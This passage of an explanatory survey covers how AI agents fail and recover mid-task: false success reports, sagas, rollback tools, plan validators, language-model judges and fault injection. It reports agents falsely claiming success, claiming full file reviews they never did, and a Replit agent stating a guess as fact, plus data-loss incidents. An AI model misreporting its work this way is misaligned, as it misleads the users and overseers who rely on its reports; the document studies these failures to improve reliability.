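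The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Fabrication rose from 17% to 26% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning. In Kraishan's study, however, the rate of noticing faults was 9 percentage points lower for the reasoning versions than for their counterparts. Both results can be true, because Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from the same agents, while Kraishan compared different versions of a model. Most of Kraishan's difference also came from Qwen3, so it may reflect that model more than reasoning in general.

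### False reports of success

An agent may also report that it has done something when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success* and measures it in 9,876 published runs of a customer service test. Eight models handled requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A program had already checked the database after each run and found it in the wrong state after 1,730 of them.

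In 616 of these failed runs (36% of them, and about 6% of all runs), the agent's last message claimed success. The share of failed runs with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified the claims by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and a person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The phrases alone can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that truthfully reported making the wrong change.

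False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone's state independently. This checking may explain the difference, but only the telecom tasks allowed it, and they differ from the others in many other ways.

In a second set of tests, agents that operate everyday apps by writing code recorded the task as a success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure needs more caution because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o, and because Advani excluded both agent designs that always record success and runs that recorded nothing.

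Asking another model to read the run and judge whether it succeeded didn't work well. Given one false success and one real success from the customer service runs, the best of five judges would pick out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to rate runs with confident closing messages as successful. A simple program trained on the wording of labelled runs reached about 83%, but it detects wording typical of false reports and doesn't check whether the refund exists.

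Agents also overstate how thorough they have been. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that were required to review a set of files and found that they left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

In those tests, the agent's history showed which files it had opened. An agent that causes a duplicate often has no such evidence, because the second charge appears only after it has finished. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Many couldn't have known about the duplicate, but after a timeout they knew the outcome had been uncertain. Their final report had a place to list uncertain operations, but in 80% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completion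 and left it empty.

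## Undoing or repairing a half-finished plan

Once an agent knows which steps took effect and which didn't, it still has to decide what to do about them. It has five options:

| Response | What it requires | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Continue another way | A different action with the same useful effect | Remains of the failed attempt, such as half-copied files |
| Repair part of the plan | Knowledge of which later steps depended on the failed one | Damage to a step that the agent wrongly thought was unaffected |
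| Roll back to a saved earlier state | A saved state, and control over everything that has changed since | Lost work, and any effects outside the saved system |
| Compensate with new actions that offset the old ones | A working opposite for each finished step | Fees, and whatever other people did in the meantime |
| Stop and hand over | An available person and an accurate record of what happened | A half-finished state until the person acts |

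The best choice changes as a plan proceeds. Suppose that during the database move, copying stops nine-tenths of the way through and the tool reports it. The old server still has every record, so the agent can try another copying tool, copy only the missing tenth, or wipe the new server and let the old one take orders again. Waiting for a person would lose the most sales, because the shop can't sell anything until someone responds.

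If the agent discovers the gap only after switching traffic, customers may have placed new orders that exist only on the new server. Going back to the old server's last state would lose them, so the agent has to copy those orders back as well.

The plan's causal links show which steps a repair needs to change. A step can stay as it is if every fact it relies on still holds.

### Sagas

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to compensate, called a *saga*. A database can normally protect a group of changes by making all of them or none, but this slows other users down badly when the group takes a long time. A saga instead splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which either happens completely or not at all. Each step has a compensating action, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. The procedure, as restated by Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*,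 comes down to this:

1. Run the steps in order. After each one, record what its compensation would need, such as a booking number.
2. If every step succeeds, the job is done.
3. If step Tⱼ fails, run Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁.

A saga whose fourth step fails therefore runs T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. The compensations run in reverse order because they have preconditions too. C₃ starts from the state that T₃ left and restores roughly the state after T₂, which is where C₂ has to start.

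That sequence has no C₄ because the procedure assumes that a failed step had no effect. If T₄ took effect and only the reply was lost, the saga will undo every step except T₄.

### A trip without a car

Suppose an agent books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $300, emails the customer to confirm the trip, and then finds that no rental car is available. The customer can't get to the hotel without one, so the agent has to call off the trip.

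| Step | Compensation | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the flight | Cancel it for a full refund | Nothing, once the refund arrives |
| 2. Book the hotel | Cancel it for a $50 fee | The customer is $50 poorer |
| 3. Send the confirmation email | None, but the agent can send a correction | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |
| 4. Rent a car | Not needed, because there is no reservation | Nothing |

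Sending the confirmation email can't be undone. A correction can tell the customer that the trip is off, but it can't refund the concert ticket she bought after reading the first email.

Undoing the steps in strict reverse order also causes trouble here, because the correction would go out before the agent had cancelled anything. If the hotel then refused to cancel, the correction would be wrong as well. It is safer to cancel both bookings, check that the cancellations worked, and then write to the customer once.

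A compensation can fail like any other step. If the hotel's website is down, the agent can keep trying, cancel the flight anyway, or stop. Cancelling the flight saves $400 but leaves the customer with a hotel room she can't get to. Stopping leaves both bookings in place, which may be better if a person can still find a car. The saga has no rule for choosing among these options, so whoever takes over needs an exact list of what the agent has and hasn't undone.

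### Letting an agent compensate

In conventional software, a programmer knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses many of its steps as it goes, so nobody can write beforehand the recovery procedure for the whole sequence. Researchers have tried both having a language model write the procedure and having ordinary software assemble it from a log.

SagaLLM takes the first approach. In its travel example, a person approves an itinerary. Language models then generate the workflow, including a compensating agent for every booking, and another agent checks each result before the system accepts it. After a failure, the system uses a dependency graph to identify the affected steps and compensates only those. It returns to the person only if it can't find a new plan that meets the constraints.

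Chang and Geng tested the idea in March 2025 on four scheduling problems, using Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one problem, wedding guests need rides from the airport and must collect a gift and some clothes before a 3 p.m. photo session. At 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport.

DeepSeek R1's revised schedule had the driver set out for the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A repair can't work if the planner rewrites what has already happened. Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but kept the old driving time. The correct calculation keeps the part of the journey that is over and multiplies only the rest:

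new travel time = time already driven + 3 × time remaining

The 40-minute drive to the wedding venue began at 12:50, so it now takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes and ends at 2:30.

This is weak evidence for SagaLLM. Chang and Geng write that only their system handled the alert correctly, but they also print a schedule from o1 that gets everyone to the venue by 2:40. They report no success rates. The problems involved only written schedules, so the system never had to cancel a real or simulated booking. SagaLLM's safety depends on language models writing correct compensations, and Chang and Geng leave formal checking of that code to future work.

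Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, handle recovery outside the agent. Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the problem looks temporary, then queries a language model for an alternative tool. If that also fails, it works backward through the log, compensates every finished step, and reports its actions to the agent. A developer can specify which tool undoes which, for example that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight". Otherwise a language model chooses the tool.

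The most relevant tests used three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each system attempted each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and again with the stronger GPT-5.4. Adding up the successes gives:

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with instructions for recovering | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
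| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

With the weaker model, RAC did much better than the other systems, but with GPT-5.4 it only matched an agent that had recovery instructions in its prompt. Perera and colleagues tested a modified version of SagaLLM because they couldn't get the published code to run.

One of the three tasks closely resembles the failed trip. The agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with GPT-5.4, and no other system did better. Perera and colleagues attribute the worse results with GPT-5.4 to hallucination. RAC should be less prone to this than the other systems, but a language model still chose the compensations in these runs. A version with compensations specified by hand ran on other tasks but not on this one, so its effect here is unknown.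 With three runs per task, chance could also explain much of the difference. The published tables are also inconsistent for one of the easier tasks, with RAC succeeding in all three runs in one table and in one of three in another.

RAC has two limitations that matter for the trip. First, if it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This keeps harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen, from blocking a recovery. But an email can't be unsent, so RAC will ignore the confirmation email unless the language model suggests a correction. Second, in the published procedure, the first failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report to the user, so if the hotel refuses to cancel, RAC never tries to cancel the flight.

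### Holding an email back

The false confirmation email would do no harm if it were never sent. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to whether it can be undone. Atomix makes bookings immediately and cancels them if the plan fails, but it holds emails and money transfers until the whole group of steps is ready to become final. In the meantime, the agent receives a message that the email is queued. If the car rental fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the flight and discards the email.

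When several agents share the same bookings, Atomix also waits until no earlier work on those bookings can still arrive. This prevents an agent from finalising a plan based on information another agent has since changed.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the queue with a real mail sink, which collects messages without delivering them to anyone. They created five situations in which a plan should be abandoned, such as a failed tool or a timeout, and ran each one 100 times per method:

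| Method | Emails sent that should not have gone out |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Saga | 400 of 500 |
| Saved progress, with repeats from the last save | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The percentages are a poor guide to how often unwanted emails would be sent in practice, because the result depends mostly on the situation. The saga, for example, sent the unwanted email in four of the five situations. Two older methods also sent no unwanted emails, but only after the researchers had written special code for the email tool.

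Atomix stood out less at general recovery. GPT-4.1 attempted 30 customer service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. With Atomix, it completed 17 without leaving unwanted effects. It completed at most two this way with each of six alternatives, including a saga, but 16 with another that saved progress and repeated from the last save. The researchers built simplified versions of all the alternatives themselves.

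The guarantee holds only if every action passes through Atomix and the developer correctly describes what each tool affects and whether its effects can be undone. In a separate test, wrong categories let 17 of 200 irreversible actions escape. The queue also can't help if the agent needs a reply to the email before it can continue.

### When rollback causes harm

Restoring a saved state resets only what the save covered, so it may not be safer than compensating, even though it doesn't require an opposite for each action. Suppose an agent saves its progress, pays a $1,200 invoice, and crashes. The software restores the save, in which the invoice is unpaid, but this doesn't change the payment service's own records. The agent then pays the invoice again, which is the correct next step given everything it can see.

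The true state has a local part and an external part. It is (l₀, e₀) before the payment and (l₁, e₁) afterward. Rolling back restores only the local part, which produces (l₀, e₁), a combination that may never have existed before. The original plan was valid from (l₀, e₀), but nobody has checked whether it is valid from (l₀, e₁).

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the key survives the restore. If the agent created the key after the save, the restore erases it, and the agent makes a new one that the service doesn't recognise. The record of keys and outgoing payments therefore has to be stored where a rollback can't erase it.

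In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, the saved-progress method sent unwanted emails after tool failures and timeouts because it repeated calls it had already made. Restoring only the agent's memory creates the same mismatch as the false failure message did in the earlier database experiment.

Conversely, if the software restores the files but not the agent's history, the agent may rely on work that no longer exists.

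### Returning to the wrong point

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both mismatches in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. Their system restores the environment and the agent's history together, but keeps separate notes on what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt. The notes can include "cabinet 1 contains a candle" but are not supposed to include "I am holding the candle", which the rollback may have made false. A language model decides when to go back and how far.

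Without any recovery method, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 68% of 271 tasks in a simulated science laboratory. It reached 70% with notes alone, 69% with rollback alone and 77% with both, so most of the benefit came from combining them.

The choice of restore point mattered too, as a comparison with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, shows:

| Where the agent resumed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback, notes only | 75.6% |
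| The very beginning | 71.6% |
| A point chosen in one step | 72.0% |
| A point chosen by first narrowing down where the error occurred | 79.7% |

Rolling back was worse than carrying on with two of the three ways of choosing the point to return to. The differences were about ten tasks, and with the smaller Qwen3-14B every kind of rollback was slightly better than none, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An older rollback method produced a clearer loss, lowering DeepSeek-V3's average success rate across three sets of tasks from 63% to 48%.

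An agent can keep returning to the wrong point, as happened in one failed run where the task was to put a clean cloth on a countertop in a simulated house. The agent, which could hold only one object at a time, picked up a hand towel. When it later tried to pick up the cloth, the simulator returned only "Nothing happens." The reviewing model attributed the failure to the sink and the other objects.

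The first two rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. The model that chose the second one counted the towel as progress worth keeping. The fourth rollback went back to the start, when the agent's hand was empty. But by then the notes listed the cloth as impossible to pick up, so the agent took the towel again. Six of the nine rollbacks returned to the same useless point. The system counts how often it has used each point so that it can avoid repeats, but the model misread a high count as a recommendation.

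A rollback can also succeed for reasons nobody has understood. In another run, the agent tried to pick up a battery that was in a different room. The simulator's error message suggested the command was badly worded, and the notes repeated this mistake. Rolling back happened to return the agent to the room with the battery, where the same command worked.

Yu and colleagues could test all this because they could reset their simulated worlds and replay the agent's actions. They point out that restoring a saved state can't retract an email that has already been sent.

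### Misjudging whether recovery is possible

The Replit agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, presenting a guess about the platform as a fact. A user who believed it might have given up on his database.

Such a mistake can also cause the loss that the agent wrongly believes has already happened. An agent that believes a database is gone may try to help by rebuilding it, but the new files may overwrite the old ones or push the last good copy out of a limited set of backups. After an apparent loss, the agent should therefore stop writing to the affected system until someone has checked what can be restored.

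The losses in the Gemini CLI and PocketOS incidents also proved less final than they first seemed. Errors occur in the other direction too, as when RAC treats an action without a compensation as having had no side effects, or a developer labels an email as reversible, so these three cases don't show that agents are usually too pessimistic. Whether an action can be undone depends in each case on what the platform or the recipient has stored, which a model can't work out from its own history. The most reliable evidence is a successful test, such as restoring a backup to a spare server before anyone needs it.

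### Why irreversible steps should come last

An irreversible step does the most damage when it succeeds and a later step fails. The chance of this is

(chance that all earlier steps succeed) × (chance that at least one later step fails)

assuming that the irreversible step itself always works. Suppose the flight, hotel and car bookings each succeed 95% of the time, independently of each other. The position of the email then determines how often a customer receives a confirmation for a trip that falls through:

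| When the email goes out | False confirmations |
|---|---|
| Before all three bookings | 14.3% |
| After the flight | 9.3% |
| After the flight and the hotel | 4.5% |
| After all three bookings | 0% |

Moving the email ensures that when a booking fails, the agent can still undo everything it has done. The change doesn't make the trip more likely to succeed.

The zero in the last row also depends on every reported success being real. If 2% of the hotel bookings reported as successful don't exist, about 2% of the confirmation emails will be false even when the email is sent last. Irreversible steps should therefore go last, and the agent should verify everything they depend on immediately beforehand. This exposes silent failures while the agent can still compensate for them.

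In the database move, deleting the old volume is already the last step. Before it runs, the agent or an operator should check several things:

- The new server has every record that the old one had when writes stopped. A simple count of all records won't do after the switch, because new orders will have raised the total on the new server.
- A backup exists on separate storage, includes the orders that the first backup missed, and can actually be restored.
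- No program still reads from or writes to the old volume.

Even then, the operator can disconnect the volume for a week before deleting it. If something still depends on the volume, it will probably fail during that week, and reconnecting the volume will fix it. Waiting adds a week of storage fees.

The comparison of records should also happen before the switch of traffic, which gets harder to reverse with each new order.

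### When the order can't be changed

When a plan has two irreversible steps, only one can be last. Putting the less reliable step first helps, unless a failure of the more reliable step would be far more harmful. For example, an agent might have to transfer money to a supplier and send an email saying it has paid. If the transfer fails 5% of the time and the email 0.1%, sending the email first leaves a false message in about 5% of cases, while transferring first leaves a payment without a message in about 0.1%.

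Recovery software can't remove the remaining risk by itself. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that ensuring either both steps happen or neither does requires the outside services to cooperate, for example by letting the agent reserve an action and confirm it later. Ordinary email servers don't offer this, so Atomix can only retry, stop, and report which action went out.

Sometimes later steps depend on the irreversible step, so the agent can't put it last. A hotel may require a non-refundable deposit before it assigns a room, and the agent can't book a transfer to the hotel until it knows the address. Or the shop may have only one storage volume large enough for its records, so the agent must erase the old copy to make room for the new one. Before erasing it, the agent can still verify the backup, which will then be the only protection the records have.

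Waiting can also make a step impossible to undo. If the hotel allows free cancellation for 24 hours and the car company takes two days to answer, the agent can no longer cancel the hotel for free by the time it has checked everything else. In an emergency, waiting may be more dangerous than acting immediately. If someone is using a stolen password to copy customer records, the operator should block it at once, even though this may interrupt a database copy halfway through.

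## Checking a plan before it runs

An agent doesn't have to recover from a faulty plan if the fault is found before the plan starts. A *validator* is a program that looks for faults beforehand by working through the plan on a written description of the world. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report that they first developed VAL, the best-known validator, for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

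### What a validator does

VAL receives the start state, the goal, the preconditions and effects of every action, and the plan. It then goes through the plan in order:

1. It begins with the list of facts that hold in the start state.
2. It looks up each precondition of the next action in that list. If one doesn't hold, it stops and reports a failure.
3. If they all hold, it updates the list with the action's effects.
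4. After the last action, it checks that every fact in the goal is on the list.

Checking a plan this way is far less work than finding one. For a plan of 20 steps with three preconditions each, VAL has to do 60 lookups and check the goal.

Suppose an agent rearranges the database move so that it deletes the old storage volume before it switches traffic to the new server. At the start, the records are on the old volume, the shop is using that volume, and customers can order. Checking the plan by hand gives:

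| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Change to the list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the data | Records on the old volume | Yes | Add "backup on separate storage" |
| 2. Stop new writes | Customers can order | Yes | Remove "customers can order"; add "writes stopped" |
| 3. Copy the data | Writes stopped; records on the old volume | Yes | Add "complete copy on the new server" |
| 4. Delete the old volume | Complete copy on the new server; backup on separate storage; old volume not in use | The last one doesn't | None, because the check ends here |
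| 5. Switch traffic | | Not checked | |

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, print VAL's output for a failed block puzzle. In the same format, the planner would receive this message about the database move:

```
Checking next happening (time 4)
Plan failed because of unsatisfied precondition in:
(delete-volume old-volume)
Plan failed to execute

Plan Repair Advice:
(delete-volume old-volume) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 4
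(Set (in-use old-volume) to false)
```

It makes sense to stop checking a plan at the first failure because, as Kumar and Cohen point out, the state after an impossible action is undefined, so any later errors may only be consequences of the first.

The advice identifies the condition that has to change but not how to change it. The obvious repair is to delete the volume after the switch, when the shop no longer uses it. But a planner could also follow the advice by shutting down the old server just before the deletion. That plan would pass a second check, although customers couldn't even browse the shop until the switch. Howey and colleagues warn that VAL's advice doesn't cover the interactions that a repair may introduce.

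### Conditions that must hold throughout

The check missed the outage because no precondition mentions browsing, and the goal describes only the final state. An *invariant* I is a condition that must be true in every state s₀, s₁, …, sₙ of a plan. The invariant "Customers can browse the shop" would have ruled out the bad repair.

A useful invariant for the database move is that, once the first backup exists, the shop always has a restorable copy besides the records it is using. Suppose the agent puts the backup on the old volume, copies the records to the new server, switches traffic, deletes the volume, and then backs up the new server. The plan ends with a backup, so it meets even a goal that requires one. But it violates the invariant between the deletion and the second backup, when the new server holds the only copy and a disk failure would destroy the business's records.

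In the 2004 version of VAL, invariants belonged to actions that take time. For example, writes must stay paused during the copying, so VAL rechecks this condition after each action that happens in the meantime. King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* lists a May 2006 version that also handles trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states.

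Some quantities change between steps, so checking only before and after each action isn't enough. One invariant in Howey and colleagues requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay above zero from t = 0 to t = 3. The value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but it is −1 at t = 1. To catch this, VAL has to find where the curve crosses zero, which is near t = 0.34 and t = 1.31.

Howey and colleagues needed this kind of check for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charged from sunlight while several activities drew power from it. In their example, the combined demand exceeds the solar supply early on, and the charge falls below the safe minimum. VAL adds up the effects of overlapping activities, so it reports the shortfall even though nobody has listed that combination as dangerous. An invariant such as "the running servers can carry the current load" would catch the overload of the three web servers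 in the same way.

### Why checking each call separately isn't enough

Agent software often checks tool calls one at a time, for instance against a list of permitted commands, so it can approve every step of a harmful plan.

Two versions of the database move could differ only in whether step 1 puts the backup on separate storage or on the old volume. Both then delete the old volume with the same command. A check that receives only that command must return the same result for both plans, so it either blocks the safe one or allows the one that destroys the backup. Better rules or a more capable model can't change this, because the command doesn't include the backup's location.

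If the check can also look up the current state, it can find out where the backup is, but it still can't account for steps that haven't happened yet. Stopping new writes looks safe when the agent requests it, but if the new server is too small for the records, the shop stops taking orders while the agent attempts a copy that can't finish. A validator that receives the whole plan, the size of the records and the new server's capacity would report the problem before the shop stops taking orders.

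### Generating and checking in a loop

VAL only checks plans, so something else has to write them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a language model should write candidate plans and external programs should check them. If a candidate fails, their criticism goes into the model's next prompt, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

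The checkers must be *sound*, meaning they never accept an invalid plan. This ensures that every plan the loop returns is valid according to the description, however weak the language model is. A weak model can only make the loop slower or leave it without a plan. If each candidate independently has a 20% chance of being valid, the probability of getting at least one valid plan in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

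The "can't plan" in the paper's title is outdated, given how well the newest models did in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. Its observation about earlier claims that models could plan is still useful. According to the summary in *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), those claims often came from tasks whose subgoals hardly interact, or from people who kept prompting until they liked the plan. In the second case, the people were resolving the interactions themselves.

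La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested a variant in which the language model writes the formal description and a conventional planning program finds the plan. The model had up to four rounds to repair its description, using error reports from the planner and from VAL or a similar tool. Each score is an average over three runs of 50 problems:

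| PlanBench task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the tools | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Block puzzles with disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The huge gain for GPT-5.4 calls for some caution. Unaided, it averaged 28%, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% on the same four tasks, which suggests that something about the set-up held GPT-5.4 back. The planning program also wrote the plans, so the experiment can't show how much the error reports contributed. The tools can also make results worse, as they did on hard Sokoban puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by itself and 20% with them.

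Feedback seems to help more when it explains why a plan failed. Verma and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4 on VAL's verdicts, either as a bare "valid" or "invalid" or with the reason for the failure. The models given reasons scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher in each of three domains, with 100 test tasks per domain. This is only indirect evidence about systems that revise a plan in response to feedback, because the models received no feedback during the test.

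Some errors have an obvious repair that doesn't require the language model. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a system for household robots that reports impossible actions, unmet goals and safety violations separately. If a grasp fails because the robot is too far away, the system inserts a step that moves it closer, and if the object is in a closed container, it adds steps to go there and open it. It queries the model only when it finds no such repair. Because an edit can make a plan worse, the system keeps the best version so far.

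### Language models as judges

Many systems use a second language model as the checker, since it can read a plan in ordinary English without a formal description. According to Kumar and Cohen, earlier research found that models were unreliable at checking their own plans. The strongest models now do much better on textbook problems.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o plans from a simplified version of PlanBench. The models either judged each plan directly or translated it into a formal model, which a conventional program then checked. Some translations contained errors that prevented any verdict. Counting those as failures gives the last column:

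| Model and method | No verdict | Correct, where there was a verdict | Correct, of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, judging directly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, translating | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 0% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o, translating | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34% |

GPT-5 did better without the formal check because errors came in when it had to write the formal description for the validator, VAL. A validator given a correct description makes no such mistakes, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 checks plans better than VAL. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. They don't report the number of plans, and the rules in these tasks are all written down, so the 99.6% may not carry over to a plan for a live system.

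Even a small error rate matters in a loop, because the planner keeps trying until something passes. Let q be the share of candidates that are valid, f the share of invalid plans that the judge accepts, and r the share of valid plans that it accepts. Among the accepted plans, the share that is invalid is

(1 − q)f / ((1 − q)f + qr)

GPT-4o's direct verdicts work out at an f of about 3% and an r of 68%. If those rates stayed the same for every planner, the results would be:

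| Valid candidates | Invalid plans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 5% | 46% |

The same judge is therefore quite safe to use with a good planner but nearly useless with a bad one. With a validator, f and every value in the right-hand column are zero, provided that the description is correct.

Other judges have much higher error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic grading, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

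Judges can also be inconsistent. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare the same set of finished plans with the reference answers three times, and the measured success rate varied by up to 12 percentage points. In the small pilot study *VReAct* (2026), a judge rejected all five plans it received. The rejections may have been correct, since only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, but they don't show that the judge can tell good plans from bad.

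A language model might still catch a danger that a validator would miss because nobody listed it. For example, it might object to a backup on the old volume because it has read about such accidents. None of these studies tested this, since they all scored the judges against answers written in advance.

### Simulation and the Perseverance drives

Engineers run the plan in a simulation when they need details that a list of facts can't describe, such as how a wheel behaves on sand. A *digital twin* is a simulation that closely copies one particular machine or system.

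On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, describes the work in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), and Anthropic describes it in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover during a drive. The drivers instead send a series of *waypoints* in advance, and the rover takes up a new set of instructions at each one.

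Claude used orbital images and slope data to plot a path in ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised the route, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. NASA's JPL ran the commands through its digital twin of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (a machine's readings of its own state). JPL describes this as a test that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic describes it as a check on the rover's projected positions and on hazards along the route.

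The engineers also reviewed the plans and made small changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. NASA JPL's summary line that the route was planned "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong. Perseverance covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second.

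The drives show that a language model can produce a route that, after simulation and human editing, works on Mars. They are very little evidence of how often it would fail. If the chance of failure on each drive is p, the probability of two successes is (1 − p)². This stays above 5% until p reaches 78%, so two successes can't rule out even a very high failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 drives without a failure.

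The drives also don't show how much the model, the twin, the engineers and the rover each contributed, since the rover has its own system for steering around obstacles between waypoints. Neither account mentions a fault that the twin caught, and the one correction they describe came from people with better pictures. A simulation without the ripples in its terrain data could not have detected this problem with the original route.

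### When the description is wrong

Validators, judges and simulations are all limited by the description of effects they use to predict each state. This description can be written as γ̂, and the real system's effects as γ. A plan that passes would work if γ̂ were correct.

Some errors in γ̂ are much easier to find than others. If the description leaves out a fact that the plan needs, the planner finds no plan and somebody looks for the reason. If it leaves out a harmful effect or a precondition, planning only gets easier. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a loop that repairs a description until a planner can use it. Its feedback locates missing facts well. But the loop ends as soon as the description is executable, so it would never reveal that deleting a volume also deletes the backup on it.

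*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses VAL to run plans already known to work against a new description. If VAL rejects an action, that action may have a wrong precondition, or an earlier one may lack an effect. If the plan runs but misses the goal, some effect is probably wrong or missing. This check mainly catches descriptions that are too strict, because a working plan will still pass if the description omits a precondition. A set of plans known to be harmful would complement it. For example, if VAL accepts a plan that deletes the only backup, the description needs another entry.

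The description can also differ from what people meant. In a trip-planning test that La Malfa and colleagues examined, the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only toward the city of departure, so some reasonable plans got no credit.

Errors that nobody thought of are more likely to appear when someone runs a step and compares the predicted state ŝ with the observed state s. Verma and colleagues use a simple measure of the difference between two states in training, and it works here too:

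d(ŝ, s) = |ŝ \ s| + |s \ ŝ|

The mismatch d is the number of facts that are in either the predicted list or the observed list, but not both. Suppose the operators rehearse the deletion on a test copy of the shop's system. According to the description, the volume will be gone and the backup will still exist, but afterwards both are gone, so d = 1. A mismatch can mean that the description is wrong or that the step failed. Repeating the rehearsal helps to tell these apart, since a wrong description should give the same mismatch every time, while an unreliable step should give it only sometimes.

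The comparison covers only what the operators record. If they list the volumes but not the backups, d is 0 and the error goes undetected. The test copy must also match the real system in the ways that affect the result. A copy that stores its backups elsewhere would give false reassurance.

An agent can make the same comparison during the real run, but for an irreversible step the result comes too late. In *As Expected?* (2026), a language model writes down what it expects from each action, except those that only gather information, and then judges whether the result matches. If it doesn't, the agent interrupts the plan. Qwen3.6-Flash judged 202 of 232 easy cases correctly (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%). The hard cases required it to interpret a change in an object's state or in how objects relate to each other. A missed side effect looks like this kind of change too. An ordinary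 program can do the comparison exactly when the expectation is a record count or a list of backups.

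## Testing a plan by making its steps fail

A plan can pass validation and still go badly when a step fails, because validation is based on every step having the effects in its description. *Fault injection* tests for this by making chosen steps fail. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

Engineers used this method on ordinary software long before agents existed. Netflix's ChaosMonkey shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) notes that such tests run in the live system, so engineers don't have to build a realistic copy. Starting with a copy is safer when the agent being tested could delete a shop's only records.

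### Setting up a test

A fault-injection test of an agent has six parts:

1. Choose the step that will fail.
2. Choose the kind of fault, and whether it happens once or every time the agent tries the step.
3. Decide what the agent will see: an error, no reply, or a false report of success.
4. Write down which final states are acceptable.
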